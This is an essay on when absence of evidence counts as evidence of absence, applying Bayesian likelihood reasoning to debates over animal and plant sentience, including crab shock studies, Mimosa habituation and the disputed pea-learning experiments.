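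In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober used the law of likelihood to work out when missing evidence matters. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the observation favours the first hypothesis, and calculating it doesn't require a prior probability for either hypothesis.

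One of his examples comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Suppose someone nets ten fish from a lake and all of them are more than ten inches long. Perhaps all the fish in the lake are that long, or only half are. If the net can catch fish of any size, this catch is certain on the first hypothesis and has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 on the second, so it strongly favours the first. But if the net has ten-inch holes, small fish would have slipped through. As long as the net was going to fill up, a catch of ten long fish was certain on both hypotheses, so it favours neither.

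Sober also considers fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, there were once creatures intermediate between them, and finding a fossil of one would support the shared ancestry. Failing to find one is some evidence against shared ancestry, but not much, because few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only some of those. So the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is not literally true, though missing evidence is usually only weak evidence of absence.

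If sentient beings are more likely than others to show a marker, they are less likely than others to lack it. Anyone who would count the marker as evidence for sentience must therefore count its absence, after a proper search, as evidence against sentience. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" fails for this reason.

### What a failed test does to the probability

In the earlier example, the lettuce-eater has a credence of 0.10 that the plant is sentient. A sentient plant would pass the test with probability 0.6, and a non-sentient one with probability 0.2. This time the plant fails the test.

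1. Her prior odds are 1/9.
2. A sentient plant would fail with probability 0.4 and a non-sentient one with probability 0.8, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.
3. Her posterior odds, by Bayes' rule, are 1/9 × 0.5 = 1/18.
4. Odds of 1 to 18 are a probability of about 0.05.

A pass, as before, would have raised her credence to 0.25. Before the test she would have expected a pass 24% of the time and a failure 76% of the time, and the average of the two possible credences, weighted that way, is the 0.10 she started with. This holds for any test, so if she thinks an experiment might raise her credence, she must also be prepared for it to lower it.

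Now suppose the test requires walking away. *Assessing negative and positive evidence for animal pain* (Elwood, 2017) describes an experiment on shore crabs, which like to hide in the dark. Each crab could enter either of two dark shelters, one of which gave it shocks. By the third trial, significantly more crabs had switched from the shock shelter to the safe one than had switched the other way. A potted fern in the shock shelter would stay where it was whether it felt nothing or was in agony, so its probability of failing the test is 1 either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her credence stays at 0.10.

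Other tests fall between these two. The figures below are invented, and all start from a credence of 0.10.

| Test | Chance of passing if sentient | Chance of passing if not | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every sentient being passes | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Most sentient beings pass | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Few beings of either kind pass | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.098 |
| No being of this kind could pass | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

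Passing the test that few beings pass would have the same likelihood ratio, 3, as passing the test that most sentient beings pass. But failing the first test is almost no evidence against sentience. Finding a marker can therefore be good evidence even if failing to find it is nearly worthless as evidence.

The lettuce-eater often won't know whether a test could have worked. She might think it equally likely that the plant faced the test that sentient plants pass with probability 0.6 and non-sentient ones with probability 0.2, or one it would fail either way. A sentient plant would then fail with probability 0.7 and a non-sentient one with probability 0.9, so a failure lowers her credence in sentience to about 0.08. Her doubt about the test makes this drop smaller, but the failure is still some evidence against sentience.

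An experimenter could test a fern on something it can do, such as growing its roots away from a harmful patch of soil. Failure would be evidence that the fern lacks feelings only if a fern with feelings would be more likely to do this than a fern without them.

### Evidence of absence and uninformative data

Researchers need to know that the animals really failed before treating a failure as evidence. A small experiment can miss an effect that exists, and standard significance tests don't show when this has happened. Such a test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as striking as the one observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, researchers reject the null hypothesis. Otherwise, they have learned only that they can't reject it.

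*The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience* (Seth and Dienes, 2017) recommends using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the effect exists, divided by their probability if it doesn't. A factor well above 1 supports the effect, a factor well below 1 supports its absence, and a factor near 1 means the experiment was too insensitive to tell.

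Suppose experimenters shock animals in one of two chambers and later let each one choose a chamber. If the animals have learned nothing, each has a 50% chance of avoiding the chamber where it was shocked. If they have learned, assume the chance is 75%.

- In a small study, 5 of 8 animals avoid the chamber. Chance would produce a result at least this strong 36% of the time. The Bayes factor is 0.95.
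- In a large study, 42 of 80 animals avoid it. Chance would produce a result at least this strong 37% of the time. The Bayes factor is about 1/11,000.

A significance test gives almost the same answer for both studies, and a careless reader might report that neither found any evidence of avoidance. But the small study is nearly worthless, while the large one is overwhelming evidence that the animals did not learn to avoid the chamber at that rate. (Real analyses usually spread the hypothesis of learning over a range of rates, which makes the factor less extreme.)

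The reasoning so far concerns only whether the animals have the marker. Seth and Dienes treat the step from the marker to sentience as a separate piece of Bayesian reasoning, and this step limits how much the experiment can change a credence in sentience. Suppose again that the probability of having the marker is 0.6 for a sentient animal and 0.2 for a non-sentient one. Complete certainty that an animal lacks the marker then lowers a credence of 0.10 only to about 0.05. For some markers, absence is no evidence at all. Ferns never walk away from anything, but this tells us nothing about whether they feel, because they would be unable to walk either way.

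Someone might object that the answer depends on a prior, and that priors let in people's prejudices about animals. Seth and Dienes reply that their method makes each person state a prior, so that others can criticise it, and that anatomy and physiology can inform it. For example, they would give an octopus a higher prior than a nautilus. Stating priors won't produce agreement about plants, but it stops people from presenting a low prior as an experimental finding.

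### Setting negative studies against positive ones

Elwood was responding to two commentators who seemed to think that a study that found no signs of pain in crustaceans should cancel one that did. He argues that the two aren't equal, because a significant result shows that the conditions affected the animals, while a non-significant one shows only that the animals tested did not respond on that occasion.

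In a later version of the shelter experiment from Elwood's laboratory, a partition let each crab reach only one shelter per training trial. At the end, the crabs did not prefer the safe shelter. Elwood thinks this failure shows more about crabs' cognitive abilities than about their pain, because remembering and comparing two places is harder than choosing between two within reach. The crabs also reduced the shocks they received, since more of them left the shock shelter as the trials went on, and they left faster. Calling the experiment negative leaves out this behaviour. Sober makes the related point that someone who fails to observe one thing has usually observed something else, and should reason from the fuller description.

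In two older studies, crustaceans given morphine stopped moving away from shocks, and the researchers concluded that it dulled their pain. Elwood's team tested this with crabs that could escape bright light by entering a dark shelter, where they would get a shock. If morphine dulled pain, drugged crabs should have been more likely to enter. They were less likely to, and tended to stay out even when there was no shock, because the drug left them unresponsive to everything for about half an hour. This negative result undermined the earlier positive ones, since it showed that the crabs would have stayed still whether or not morphine relieved any pain. It didn't show that crabs feel no pain, because there is little reason to expect crabs to respond to morphine as mammals do.

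Elwood interprets a study of honeybees similarly. Injured bees did not prefer morphine more than uninjured bees did. This could mean that bees don't feel pain, that they do but swallowed morphine doesn't relieve it, or that morphine relieves it too slowly for a bee sampling both solutions to tell which one helped. In the last two cases, the bees were in pain and the test would have missed it.

Elwood goes too far, though, when he endorses the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If a crab passes one test with a likelihood ratio of 3, a credence of 0.10 rises to 0.25. If the crab also fails an independent test with a ratio of 0.5, the two results together multiply the odds by 1.5, and the credence rises only to 0.14. Elwood is right that one negative result need not cancel one positive result, but a failure on a sensitive enough test could more than cancel it.

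### The dispute over the starting assumption

Scientists who study animal minds usually assume that an animal lacks a mental state until the evidence shows otherwise. Many misleadingly call this assumption the null hypothesis. In a significance test, the null hypothesis is a statement about data, such as "half the crabs will choose each shelter". "Crabs feel nothing" is a claim about crabs' minds, and failing to reject the statement about shelters does not support it.

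The sceptical default partly reflects a general preference among scientists for missing a truth over announcing a falsehood. Birch (2018), in *Animal cognition and human values*, argues that this preference is often wrong for scientists who advise on animal welfare. If they deny that an animal feels pain and it does, the law may let people cut off its limbs without anaesthetic. If they affirm that it feels pain and it doesn't, no animal is much worse off. He proposes that an adviser should affirm that a species has some mental state when

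*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of wrongly affirming it / cost of wrongly denying it,

where *p* is the probability that the species has the state. If wrongly denying pain is 99 times as bad as wrongly affirming it, the adviser should affirm pain whenever *p* is above 0.01. If the errors are equally bad, *p* has to be above 0.5.

The same rule can require more evidence. In one study, cows' heart rates rose when they worked out how to press a button that opened a gate to food. The cows may have enjoyed learning, or they may have been frustrated. If farmers installed puzzles because of this study and the cows did not enjoy them, the puzzles could stress the animals and use up money that would have helped them in other ways. Birch therefore rejects a policy of giving animals the benefit of the doubt about every mental state.

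In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to letting scientists weigh consequences at all. He argued that they usually can't foresee these, and that judgements of value belong to voters and lawmakers. Birch replies that the consequences of wrongly denying pain are easy to foresee, and that the animals can't speak to lawmakers themselves.

However, his formula counts only the welfare of non-human animals, because other people already represent human interests when governments make policy. If wrongly affirming pain does not harm other animals, the right-hand side is zero, and the adviser should affirm pain at any probability above zero. A minister who then heard that lobsters feel pain couldn't tell whether the adviser's credence was 0.02 or 0.98. Seth and Dienes avoid this problem by separating the strength of the evidence from the amount of evidence needed for action, so an adviser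 can report a credence of 0.05 and separately explain why that might be enough to act on.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews wants scientists to reverse their default and assume that all animals are conscious. Consciousness here means felt experience of any kind, which is broader than sentience. Her 2024 argument starts from the nematode worm, which shows enough markers to raise people's confidence that it is conscious. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, Andrews says people must accept that the worm is conscious, reject the particular markers it shows, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She takes the last option. She argues that only a secure theory of consciousness could answer that question, and that scientists are more likely to find one if they make her assumption and study *how* animals are conscious.

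Andrews cites a precedent for her approach in *What is it like to be a crab?*. Francis Crick and Christof Koch helped to found the modern science of consciousness in 1990 by assuming that "higher mammals" have some of its essential features. Decades of research followed, but most of it concerned vision in humans and monkeys, whose brains are very complicated. Biologists usually begin with simple systems, and Andrews thinks the nematode would be a better place to start.

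Critics can accept that this proposal would help research and still doubt that it is true. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, distinguishes a working hypothesis, which scientists adopt because it leads to new questions, from the hypothesis that the evidence best supports. He agrees with Andrews that assuming consciousness is often productive. But he prefers that people base their beliefs on a starting probability that is not close to 0 or 1, at least for beings that seem relevantly similar to ones known to be conscious. He also worries that people will mistake a working hypothesis for a finding. He cites Mike Dacey, who would have no default and would favour an explanation only when the evidence supports it over its rivals.

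Others would keep the markers and improve them. Brown and Birch ask how the nematode makes its trade-offs, which removes much of the pressure to either accept that the worm is conscious or abandon the method. A broader objection from Andrews (2022) is harder to dismiss. *All Animals are Conscious* argues that searching for markers all but guarantees a positive answer for any animal researchers select, even a sponge. If so, researchers are nearly certain to find *some* marker whether or not the animal is conscious, so finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The fern had the opposite problem, since it was bound to fail. The remedy is to say in advance which markers would count and how many the animal could lack and still pass.

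### Whether missing markers can count against sentience

Andrews also doubts that missing markers show much. According to *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, Faunalytics' summary of her paper, people can't count the lack of a central nervous system against an animal because they don't know which kind of nervous system consciousness needs. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding calls this the asymmetry view, which holds that markers can show that consciousness is present but their absence shows nothing. Crump and colleagues, by contrast, consider sentience unlikely, even in an animal with one indicator, if high-quality research shows that it lacks the others.

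Branding traces the disagreement to how people choose markers of consciousness. Someone who chooses them by analogy with humans has reason to worry about missing minds unlike our own. Someone who thinks consciousness serves the same function in every species, such as weighing competing needs, can test whether an animal performs that function and count failure as evidence that the animal isn't conscious. Branding sides with the asymmetry view because nobody has established that consciousness serves the same function in every species.

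Andrews has compared marker tests to Covid tests. Branding points out that a negative Covid test does lower the probability that someone is infected, and suggests metal detectors as a better comparison. A detector can miss metals that conduct electricity poorly, such as titanium, so finding nothing is evidence only against the presence of metals it can detect.

But this doesn't quite establish Branding's asymmetry. If detectable metal becomes less likely, metal in general does too, because a silent detector doesn't make titanium more common. Suppose the lettuce-eater's 0.10 credence in a plant's sentience consists of 0.06 for a kind much like an animal's and 0.04 for some unfamiliar kind. If a perfect test for the animal kind comes back negative, her credence falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 0.04. If she had instead put 0.005 on the animal kind and 0.095 on the unfamiliar kind, it would fall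 only to about 0.095.

Plants have no neurons and live very differently from animals, so if they are sentient, their sentience is probably of the unfamiliar kind. A plant's failure on tests designed for animals should therefore make little difference to how likely we think plant sentience is. People who already think it very unlikely can still do so, but mainly because of their prior. In a 2020 survey that Andrews cites, 7.23% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that plants are conscious, compared with 24.18% for worms and 65.29% for fish.

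Andrews's default assumption of consciousness covers only animals, and it isn't obvious why. Sponges are animals, but like plants they have no neurons and mostly stay in one place. She suggests that scientists may some day find it useful to study consciousness in plants and fungi too. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, she also accepts that research might show that some animals are not conscious. But until there is a theory that could show this, it is hard to see what would count against her assumption.

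Plant scientists argue about the burden of proof more directly. In *Plant sentience*, Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023) say that plant sentience is an extraordinary claim and that its proponents have not accepted the full burden of proving it. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo, whose work they were criticising, warn of double standards in MINT Lab's *Plant sentience revisited*. Both sides have a point. "Extraordinary" can reasonably mean that the prior is low, in which case reaching the same credence does require stronger evidence. But a given likelihood ratio should multiply the odds of sentience by the same factor for a plant as for a crab, so a critic who also discounts the ratio because the subject is a plant has counted the low prior twice.

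### From "no evidence" to "morally irrelevant"

Someone who argues that plants are morally irrelevant because there is no evidence that they suffer has skipped two steps. She first needs to show that suffering in plants is very improbable, which requires either a sensitive search or a low prior that she can defend on other grounds. She then needs a moral premise about which risks people may ignore, because a very low probability of suffering doesn't by itself make plants morally irrelevant, even if only sentient beings have moral standing.

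No experiment on plants can supply that premise. Surgeons once operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, but even a surgeon who thinks there is only a 5% chance that a newborn would feel the knife should use one if it is safe. The same surgeon might give a carrot a 5% chance of feeling, pull it up anyway, and see no inconsistency. The two cases differ in how bad the suffering would be and how much one would have to give up to prevent it. A 5% chance is also too large to ignore as a tiny risk. According to Sebo, philosophers who think that people may ignore tiny risks set the limit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 quadrillion.

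Still, there is a good case for something like the original inference. Nobody has ruled out that stones or rivers feel. If the bare possibility of suffering were enough to require investigation, the lettuce-eater would have to investigate everything she touched, and she would have no time for more plausible cases such as crabs. To act at all, people have to ignore most possibilities without testing them.

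Speculation doesn't help her decide either. Mowing might hurt the grass, but grass might also suffer from growing too long, in which case mowing would relieve it. If she knows nothing about what grass would find unpleasant, the possible harm of mowing is offset by the possible harm of not mowing. The two may not balance exactly. Elwood thinks it reasonable to assume that pain evolved because it helps animals survive, and if something similar held for plants, a plant that felt anything would be more likely to dislike damage than to enjoy it. But this reason comes from biology, and there is no similar reason to think that stones would dislike damage.

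The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes a version of this case about plants in *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*. He grants that plants learn, remember and communicate. But robots and software can do all of that too, so he thinks these abilities raise the probability that plants feel at most infinitesimally. In terms of Bayes' rule, he is saying that these abilities are about as likely in things that don't feel as in things that do. This reasoning is sound as long as it compares robots and software with what plants actually do, rather than relying on a loose word like "learning" that covers many different processes.

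These arguments justify setting aside even an untested possibility when there is no specific reason to think it true, because people have limited time and better-supported claims to consider. Setting aside the possibility that a being feels doesn't establish that it feels nothing, and the justification ends once somebody has a specific reason to think that this kind of being might feel. Nobody has ever had such a reason for shoes, but whether anybody has one for plants depends on how plants respond to damage and what mechanisms produce those responses.

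## What experiments on plants have and have not shown

People who think plants might be sentient cite experiments in which damaged leaves released chemical alarm signals, ether stopped Venus flytraps from closing, and pea seedlings seemed to learn where light would come from. Critics accept some of these results and dispute others. Much of the argument is about what the results would show if they were all correct, because people use them to support four different claims.

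A plant signals when a change in one part alters what another part does, and it learns when past events alter how it responds later. Neither implies consciousness, meaning felt experience of any kind. Pain requires more than consciousness, since a plant might be conscious of light without anything ever feeling bad to it.

For each result, the lettuce-eater can ask whether it would have been less likely if plants felt nothing. If not, the result should not change her credence that plants feel, however surprising it is.

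### Backster's polygraph

In 1966 Cleve Backster, an American polygraph examiner, attached electrodes to a leaf of an office plant and reported that the trace jumped when he thought about burning the leaf. Two years later he published an experiment in which a machine tipped live brine shrimp into boiling water at random times while he recorded plants in other rooms. He reported that the plants reacted to the deaths. Peter Tompkins and Christopher Bird relied on his work in their popular book *The Secret Life of Plants*, as Forsman and Jussila recount in *Plant emotion revisited* (2026).

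In 1975 Kenneth Horowitz, Donald Lewis and Edgar Gasteiger published a more tightly controlled version of the shrimp experiment in *Science*. They found no relationship between the deaths of the shrimp and the plants' electrical activity.

Backster's first observation was nearly worthless as evidence, because the electrical resistance of a leaf can shift for many ordinary reasons, such as a loose electrode or a change in humidity. The shrimp experiment was better, since it tested a prediction that could fail. No failed test could count against the claim if believers replied that plants react only for people who care about them.

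The 1975 result bears only on Backster's claim that plants can detect the killing of shrimp in another room. A plant could lack that ability and still feel pain when cut.

### Signals from damaged leaves

Masatsugu Toyota and colleagues reported a much more robust result in *Science* in 2018. They engineered thale cress, a small weed that many laboratories use, to glow wherever calcium rose inside its cells. When a caterpillar bit a leaf or a researcher cut one, a wave of calcium spread through the plant at about a millimetre per second. It reached distant leaves within minutes, and they then activated chemical defences. Glutamate triggered the wave, and plants with faulty versions of certain glutamate-receptor genes transmitted it poorly.

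The wave is good evidence of signalling but almost no evidence of feeling, because a plant that felt nothing would benefit just as much from a system that prepared its other leaves for attack. The result was easy to read as a discovery of something like pain because glutamate also carries signals between nerve cells in animals.

In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) compare the electrical signals in this response with pain signals in animals. Wounding or burning a plant sends a slow change in voltage, called a variation potential, along the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar. It moves at about 0.001 metres per second, while the slow nerve fibres that carry pain signals in people conduct at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. A variation potential lasts for more than five minutes and fades with distance, and the plant needs between ten minutes and several hours before it can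 produce another. Animal nerves carry information in how rapidly they fire, which variation potentials can't do. Glutamate receptors in plants seem mainly to control the flow of calcium.

These differences undermine the argument that plants feel pain because their wound signals resemble ours, but they don't show that plants feel no pain. Any feeling plants had might be as slow as their other responses. Even a close resemblance wouldn't have shown that plants feel pain, because in animals these signals are only nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, which can occur without pain.

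In another well-known study, published in *Cell* in 2023, Itzhak Khait and colleagues reported that tomato and tobacco plants gave off ultrasonic clicks when they were short of water or had cut stems. Stressed plants clicked roughly 10 to 35 times an hour, while undisturbed ones clicked less than once an hour. Software could often distinguish dry plants from cut ones by their sounds.

Some headlines described the clicks of drying plants as screaming. The clicks most likely come from air bubbles forming and bursting in the vessels that carry water up the stem, and a drying stem would make them whether or not the plant felt thirsty. They may help a farmer or an insect tell which plants are dry, but that doesn't show that the plants feel anything.

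### Plants under ether

Ken Yokawa and colleagues (2018) exposed Venus flytraps, sundews, pea tendrils and the leaves of *Mimosa pudica*, the "sensitive plant", to anaesthetics, and all of them stopped moving. In the flytraps, ether blocked the action potentials, the brief electrical pulses that make the trap close. Ether also makes people unconscious, but this does not show that the plants were conscious before they were exposed to it.

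The same study gives a good reason to resist this inference. Anaesthetics also slowed the germination of cress seeds and the build-up of chlorophyll in cress seedlings, and hardly anyone would conclude that these processes require consciousness. Scientists still disagree about exactly how anaesthetics work, but the drugs affect membranes and the proteins in them, which all cells have. If ether blocks the pulse that closes the trap, the trap will stay open whether or not the plant felt anything. Elwood's experiments on crabs had a similar problem, because morphine made the crabs unresponsive to everything.

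### The Mimosa plants that stopped folding

*Mimosa* folds its leaves within seconds when something touches or shakes it, probably as a defence against animals that would eat them. Closed leaves photosynthesise up to 40% less, so if the disturbance is harmless and keeps happening, the plant would do better to stop responding. Researchers call such a decline in response habituation, and many consider it the simplest form of learning.

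In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues tested for habituation by dropping potted plants 15 centimetres down a steel rail onto foam. They trained 56 plants, half in dim light and half in bright light, with seven rounds of 60 drops in one day. The leaves closed at first, but began to reopen after four to six drops and had stopped closing by the end of training. The plants in dim light, for which losing photosynthesis was more harmful, habituated faster and more completely.

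To check whether the plants had stopped folding their leaves because they were exhausted, the researchers put them on a laboratory shaker for five seconds. The leaves folded as fully as those of untrained plants, so they could still fold. After the plants recovered, the researchers dropped them again, and the leaves stayed open.

The shaking test doesn't rule out a general loss of sensitivity. If the shaking was more violent than the fall, a plant that had become less sensitive to all movement would still have folded when shaken. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) describes an older experiment with the same weakness. *Mimosa* leaflets that had stopped folding for a drop of water still folded for a finger, but a finger may press harder than a drop. A better test would use a new stimulus that is no stronger than the old one.

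The effect seems to last. Six days later, the habituated response was unchanged in the dim-light plants and had declined by 23% in the others. After a month without disturbance, plants that the researchers had moved from dim to bright light still behaved as they had at the end of training. Gagliano and colleagues admit that the plants might have habituated again from scratch during the six-day retest, because the leaves were measured only after all 60 drops. But some plants didn't close fully even at the start of the retest, and those that did reopened after two or three drops, which suggests that some of the effect had persisted.

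Other researchers have found a less consistent pattern. According to *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2017 study of *Mimosa* found that the closure time sometimes increased as researchers kept touching the leaves. This result is compatible with habituation to falls, since the effect of repetition can depend on the strength and duration of the stimulus.

*Mimosa*, then, probably changes its response through experience and keeps the change for weeks. Gagliano and colleagues go further, describing the plants as perceiving the fall and choosing not to respond. The experiment does not distinguish a choice from a weakened reflex. Single cells can also learn in this simple way, so unless they feel, habituation is about as likely without feeling as with it.

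### The pea experiment and the attempt to repeat it

Associative learning is more demanding, because the learner has to connect two different things. Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food was coming and began to salivate at the sound alone. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) tried to train pea seedlings in a similar way, with blue light in place of the food and a breeze in place of the sound.

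Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan began to blow into one arm, and an hour later a blue light came on. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for others always in the opposite arm. The researchers kept changing which arm had the light, so that only the fan predicted where it would be.

On the fourth day the seedlings reached the fork. The researchers left 19 of them undisturbed, and all 19 grew into the arm where the light had last shone. They exposed the other 26 to the fan without the light, placing it so that, going by the training, light would be expected in the other arm. Of the 13 seedlings trained with the fan and light in the same arm, 8 grew towards the fan, and of the 13 trained with them in opposite arms, 9 grew away from it.

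In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, the training worked only when it took place during the daytime phase of the plants' temperature cycle. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that plants learn by association.

Another explanation, which Markel (2020) set out to test in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, is that the fan might disrupt the seedlings' growth towards the last light, so that they grow into either arm at random. In the first experiment, 17 of the 26 seedlings followed their training. If each had a 50% chance of doing so, 17 or more would do so about 8% of the time. The difference from the undisturbed seedlings is striking, but disruption would also produce a difference. In a pilot study, peas grew at random when there were lights in both arms and a fan in one, so the fan didn't attract or repel them. But the pilot couldn't show whether a fan interferes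 with the effect of an earlier light. The second experiment adds some support for learning, since most of the seedlings with daytime training again grew towards the fan.

Markel repeated the main experiment with 203 seedlings that grew well enough to be included. An observer with no other part in the study scored them while the experimenter was in a separate room. In the original study, the experimenters had also done the scoring. Markel found no significant effect of training in either group.

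However, Markel's undisturbed seedlings showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. In Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, the original team replied that this made the test unsuitable, just as a dog can't be trained with food that doesn't reliably make it salivate. They suggested that stray light had disrupted the plants' responses, because Markel's tubes stood close together in a small cabinet, while their own had been about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

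Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepted that the seedlings' weak response to light had made learning harder to detect, but doubted that stray light explained it, because nearly all the light reaching a seedling came from inside its own tube. Markel found it more surprising that, in the original experiment, every undisturbed pea grew towards the light after a single hour of exposure, even though earlier exposures had come from the other direction. Experiments on growth towards light usually last three hours or more and light the plant from one side. Thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour, and the light in these tubes came mostly from above.

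Cvrčková and a colleague (2021) point out in *Associative learning in plants* that Gagliano's seedlings grew under white fluorescent lamps before training, while Markel's grew under a mixture of red and blue LEDs. Both sides had missed this difference. The colour of the light a plant grows in can change its shape and later responses. But the researchers add that if pea learning depends on such details, the learning may not matter much in nature.

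Gagliano's team is right that Markel's experiment was a weak test of learning, but the experiment still counts against the original claim. If each undisturbed seedling had a 75% chance of following the last light, all 19 would do so only about 0.4% of the time. The two laboratories were therefore probably not observing the same behaviour, and nobody has established why their results differed. Markel also ran a useful control, in which seedlings trained with light alone met a fan for the first time on the last day. But there was hardly any growth towards the last light for the fan to disrupt, so the control couldn't settle the matter either.

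The next step is to find conditions in which untrained peas reliably follow the last light, and then repeat the whole experiment with blind scoring. That may be difficult. Markel had to exclude about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly, and MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems that the lab's researchers had when they tried to repeat the experiment, from germinating the seeds to building the apparatus.

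### Learning without feeling

Gagliano has argued elsewhere that learning by association, if peas do it, points to "internal value systems based on feelings". The most direct evidence against that inference comes from rats whose spinal cords had been surgically disconnected from their brains.

Mallatt and colleagues describe an experiment on rats whose spinal cords had been isolated from their brains. Researchers gave a rat's leg a mild shock just before a tail shock that dulls the tail's response to heat. After several pairings, the leg shock alone dulled the response. In another experiment, a rat's foot received a shock whenever the leg drifted down into a salt solution, and the isolated cord learned to hold the leg up for longer. Most scientists think that an isolated spinal cord feels nothing. If they are right, something without feelings can learn that one event predicts another, and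 even learn to avoid a harmful stimulus.

Mallatt and colleagues conclude that associative learning in plants would be irrelevant to whether plants are conscious, which is nearly right. Perhaps a sentient plant would be slightly more likely to learn this way than a non-sentient one, say with probability 0.5 rather than 0.4. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.25, which would raise a credence of 0.02 in plant sentience to only about 0.025. More demanding kinds of learning might be stronger evidence, but nobody has yet shown them in plants.

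### The dispute over plant consciousness

The idea that plants have something like a brain is older than any of these experiments. Pecere (2026), in *Plant cognition after Darwin*, traces it to *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880), in which Charles and Francis Darwin compared the tip of a root to the brain of a simple animal, while noting that plants have no nerves. Gustav Fechner had gone much further, arguing that plant fibres might be as fit for feeling as nerves, though he admitted he lacked the evidence.

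The more careful modern proponents, such as Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, argue that plant sentience is an open question and do not claim that anyone has proved it. They argue that plants behave flexibly enough to make sentience worth investigating, and that critics who insist on neurons have decided the question in advance. This objection has some merit, since nobody knows that only neurons can produce experience. That is a reason to keep an open mind about which structures might allow a plant to feel, but evidence that plants feel anything is still needed.

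Anthony Trewavas, a plant biologist at Edinburgh, makes a bolder case in *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* (2021). Because consciousness is hard to establish in anything that can't talk, he proposes studying awareness instead. He argues that all organisms are aware because they detect changes around them and adjust their behaviour to survive. Since many authors use "awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably, he concludes that plants are conscious too.

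"Aware" has two senses here. Plants are certainly aware if the word means detecting a change and responding usefully. But people who equate awareness with consciousness mean felt awareness, which detecting and responding don't establish.

Trewavas also appeals to integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together carry information they would not carry separately. The theory doesn't require neurons. He locates consciousness in the meristems, the regions of dividing cells at the tips of shoots and roots. If someone cuts a meristem in half lengthwise, neither half works until it has regenerated. He says this is what one would expect of a system with integrated information.

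Losing a function after a cut is also what one would expect of many things that need all their parts, including a bicycle. It is not a measurement of integrated information, and Trewavas accepts that scientists still have to identify the different states that a meristem can be in. Someone who already believes the theory has a reason to give plants a higher prior, regardless of the results from dropping *Mimosa*, but others will learn little from the meristem. At most, the theory implies that plants are conscious, which leaves open whether anything feels good or bad to them.

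Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued in 2019 that plants neither have consciousness nor need it. *Debunking a myth*, by Mallatt, Taiz and colleagues, examines 12 claims made by proponents of plant consciousness and rejects all of them. One is that every living cell is conscious, which would make plants conscious too. Mallatt and colleagues reply that damage to the brain diminishes a person's consciousness, while losing other cells does not. A related claim is that plants have a command centre in the root tip, just behind the growing point. In maize, all the cells in that zone move out of it about every 4.7 hours, which would make it an unlikely place for a stable network for feeling or memory.

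The strongest point Mallatt and colleagues make may be that nobody has detected electrical feedback in a plant. In the brains of conscious people, regions send signals back and forth, and many researchers think that consciousness depends on this. But Mallatt and colleagues also say that scientists understand electrical signalling far less well in plants than in animals. They reasonably offer this as a warning against speculation, but it also means that people may not have searched hard enough for the apparent lack of feedback to be strong evidence against plant consciousness.

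They also deny that plants anticipate anything. Roots and vines follow a trail of light, water or chemicals, whereas some hunting spiders can look at prey from a height, climb down to where they can't see it, and still usually pick the path that leads to it. No experiment has yet tested whether a plant can find a goal after the trail has gone. The contrast is useful, although the explanation of the spiders' behaviour is also disputed. Birch reports that Louise Barrett explains similar behaviour by a simple rule for scanning along horizontal lines until there is a break.

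Mallatt and colleagues test for feelings by asking whether an organism can learn a new behaviour that uses its whole body, as a rat does when it learns to walk to a lever and press it. Vertebrates, arthropods, octopuses, squid and cuttlefish pass. The test is sensible for animals, but an oak would fail it whether or not it felt anything. They also warn that belief in plant consciousness could misdirect research funding and increase opposition to genetically modified crops. Those are reasons to be careful about announcing that plants are conscious, but they have no bearing on whether plants are conscious.

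One can accept nearly all the evidence of signalling and still deny that plants feel. Forsman and Jussila propose that plants have an "emotion system" that coordinates their responses, somewhat as emotions coordinate an animal's, but without the plants experiencing anything. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) similarly treats plant memory as a capacity to retain information, and does not imply that plants have anything like human consciousness. Researchers could settle much of the dispute over words like "memory" and "intelligence" without changing how likely anyone thinks it is that plants can suffer.

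### Birch's argument from animal development

Plants are good at adjusting their growth to their surroundings, an ability biologists call developmental plasticity. A shaded plant grows longer stems, for example, and a root bends around a stone. In time-lapse films, this growth looks a lot like purposeful movement.

Birch argues that plasticity in how plants develop is no evidence of sentience. Animals also show remarkable plasticity as they develop, and nobody takes this as a sign that they feel. For example, finding flexible development in placozoans, which are tiny, flat animals without neurons, wouldn't make them any more likely to be sentient. Sentience appears late in an animal's development and doesn't normally guide it. To count plasticity as evidence in plants, someone would have to suppose that sentience guides development in plants even though it doesn't normally do so in animals.

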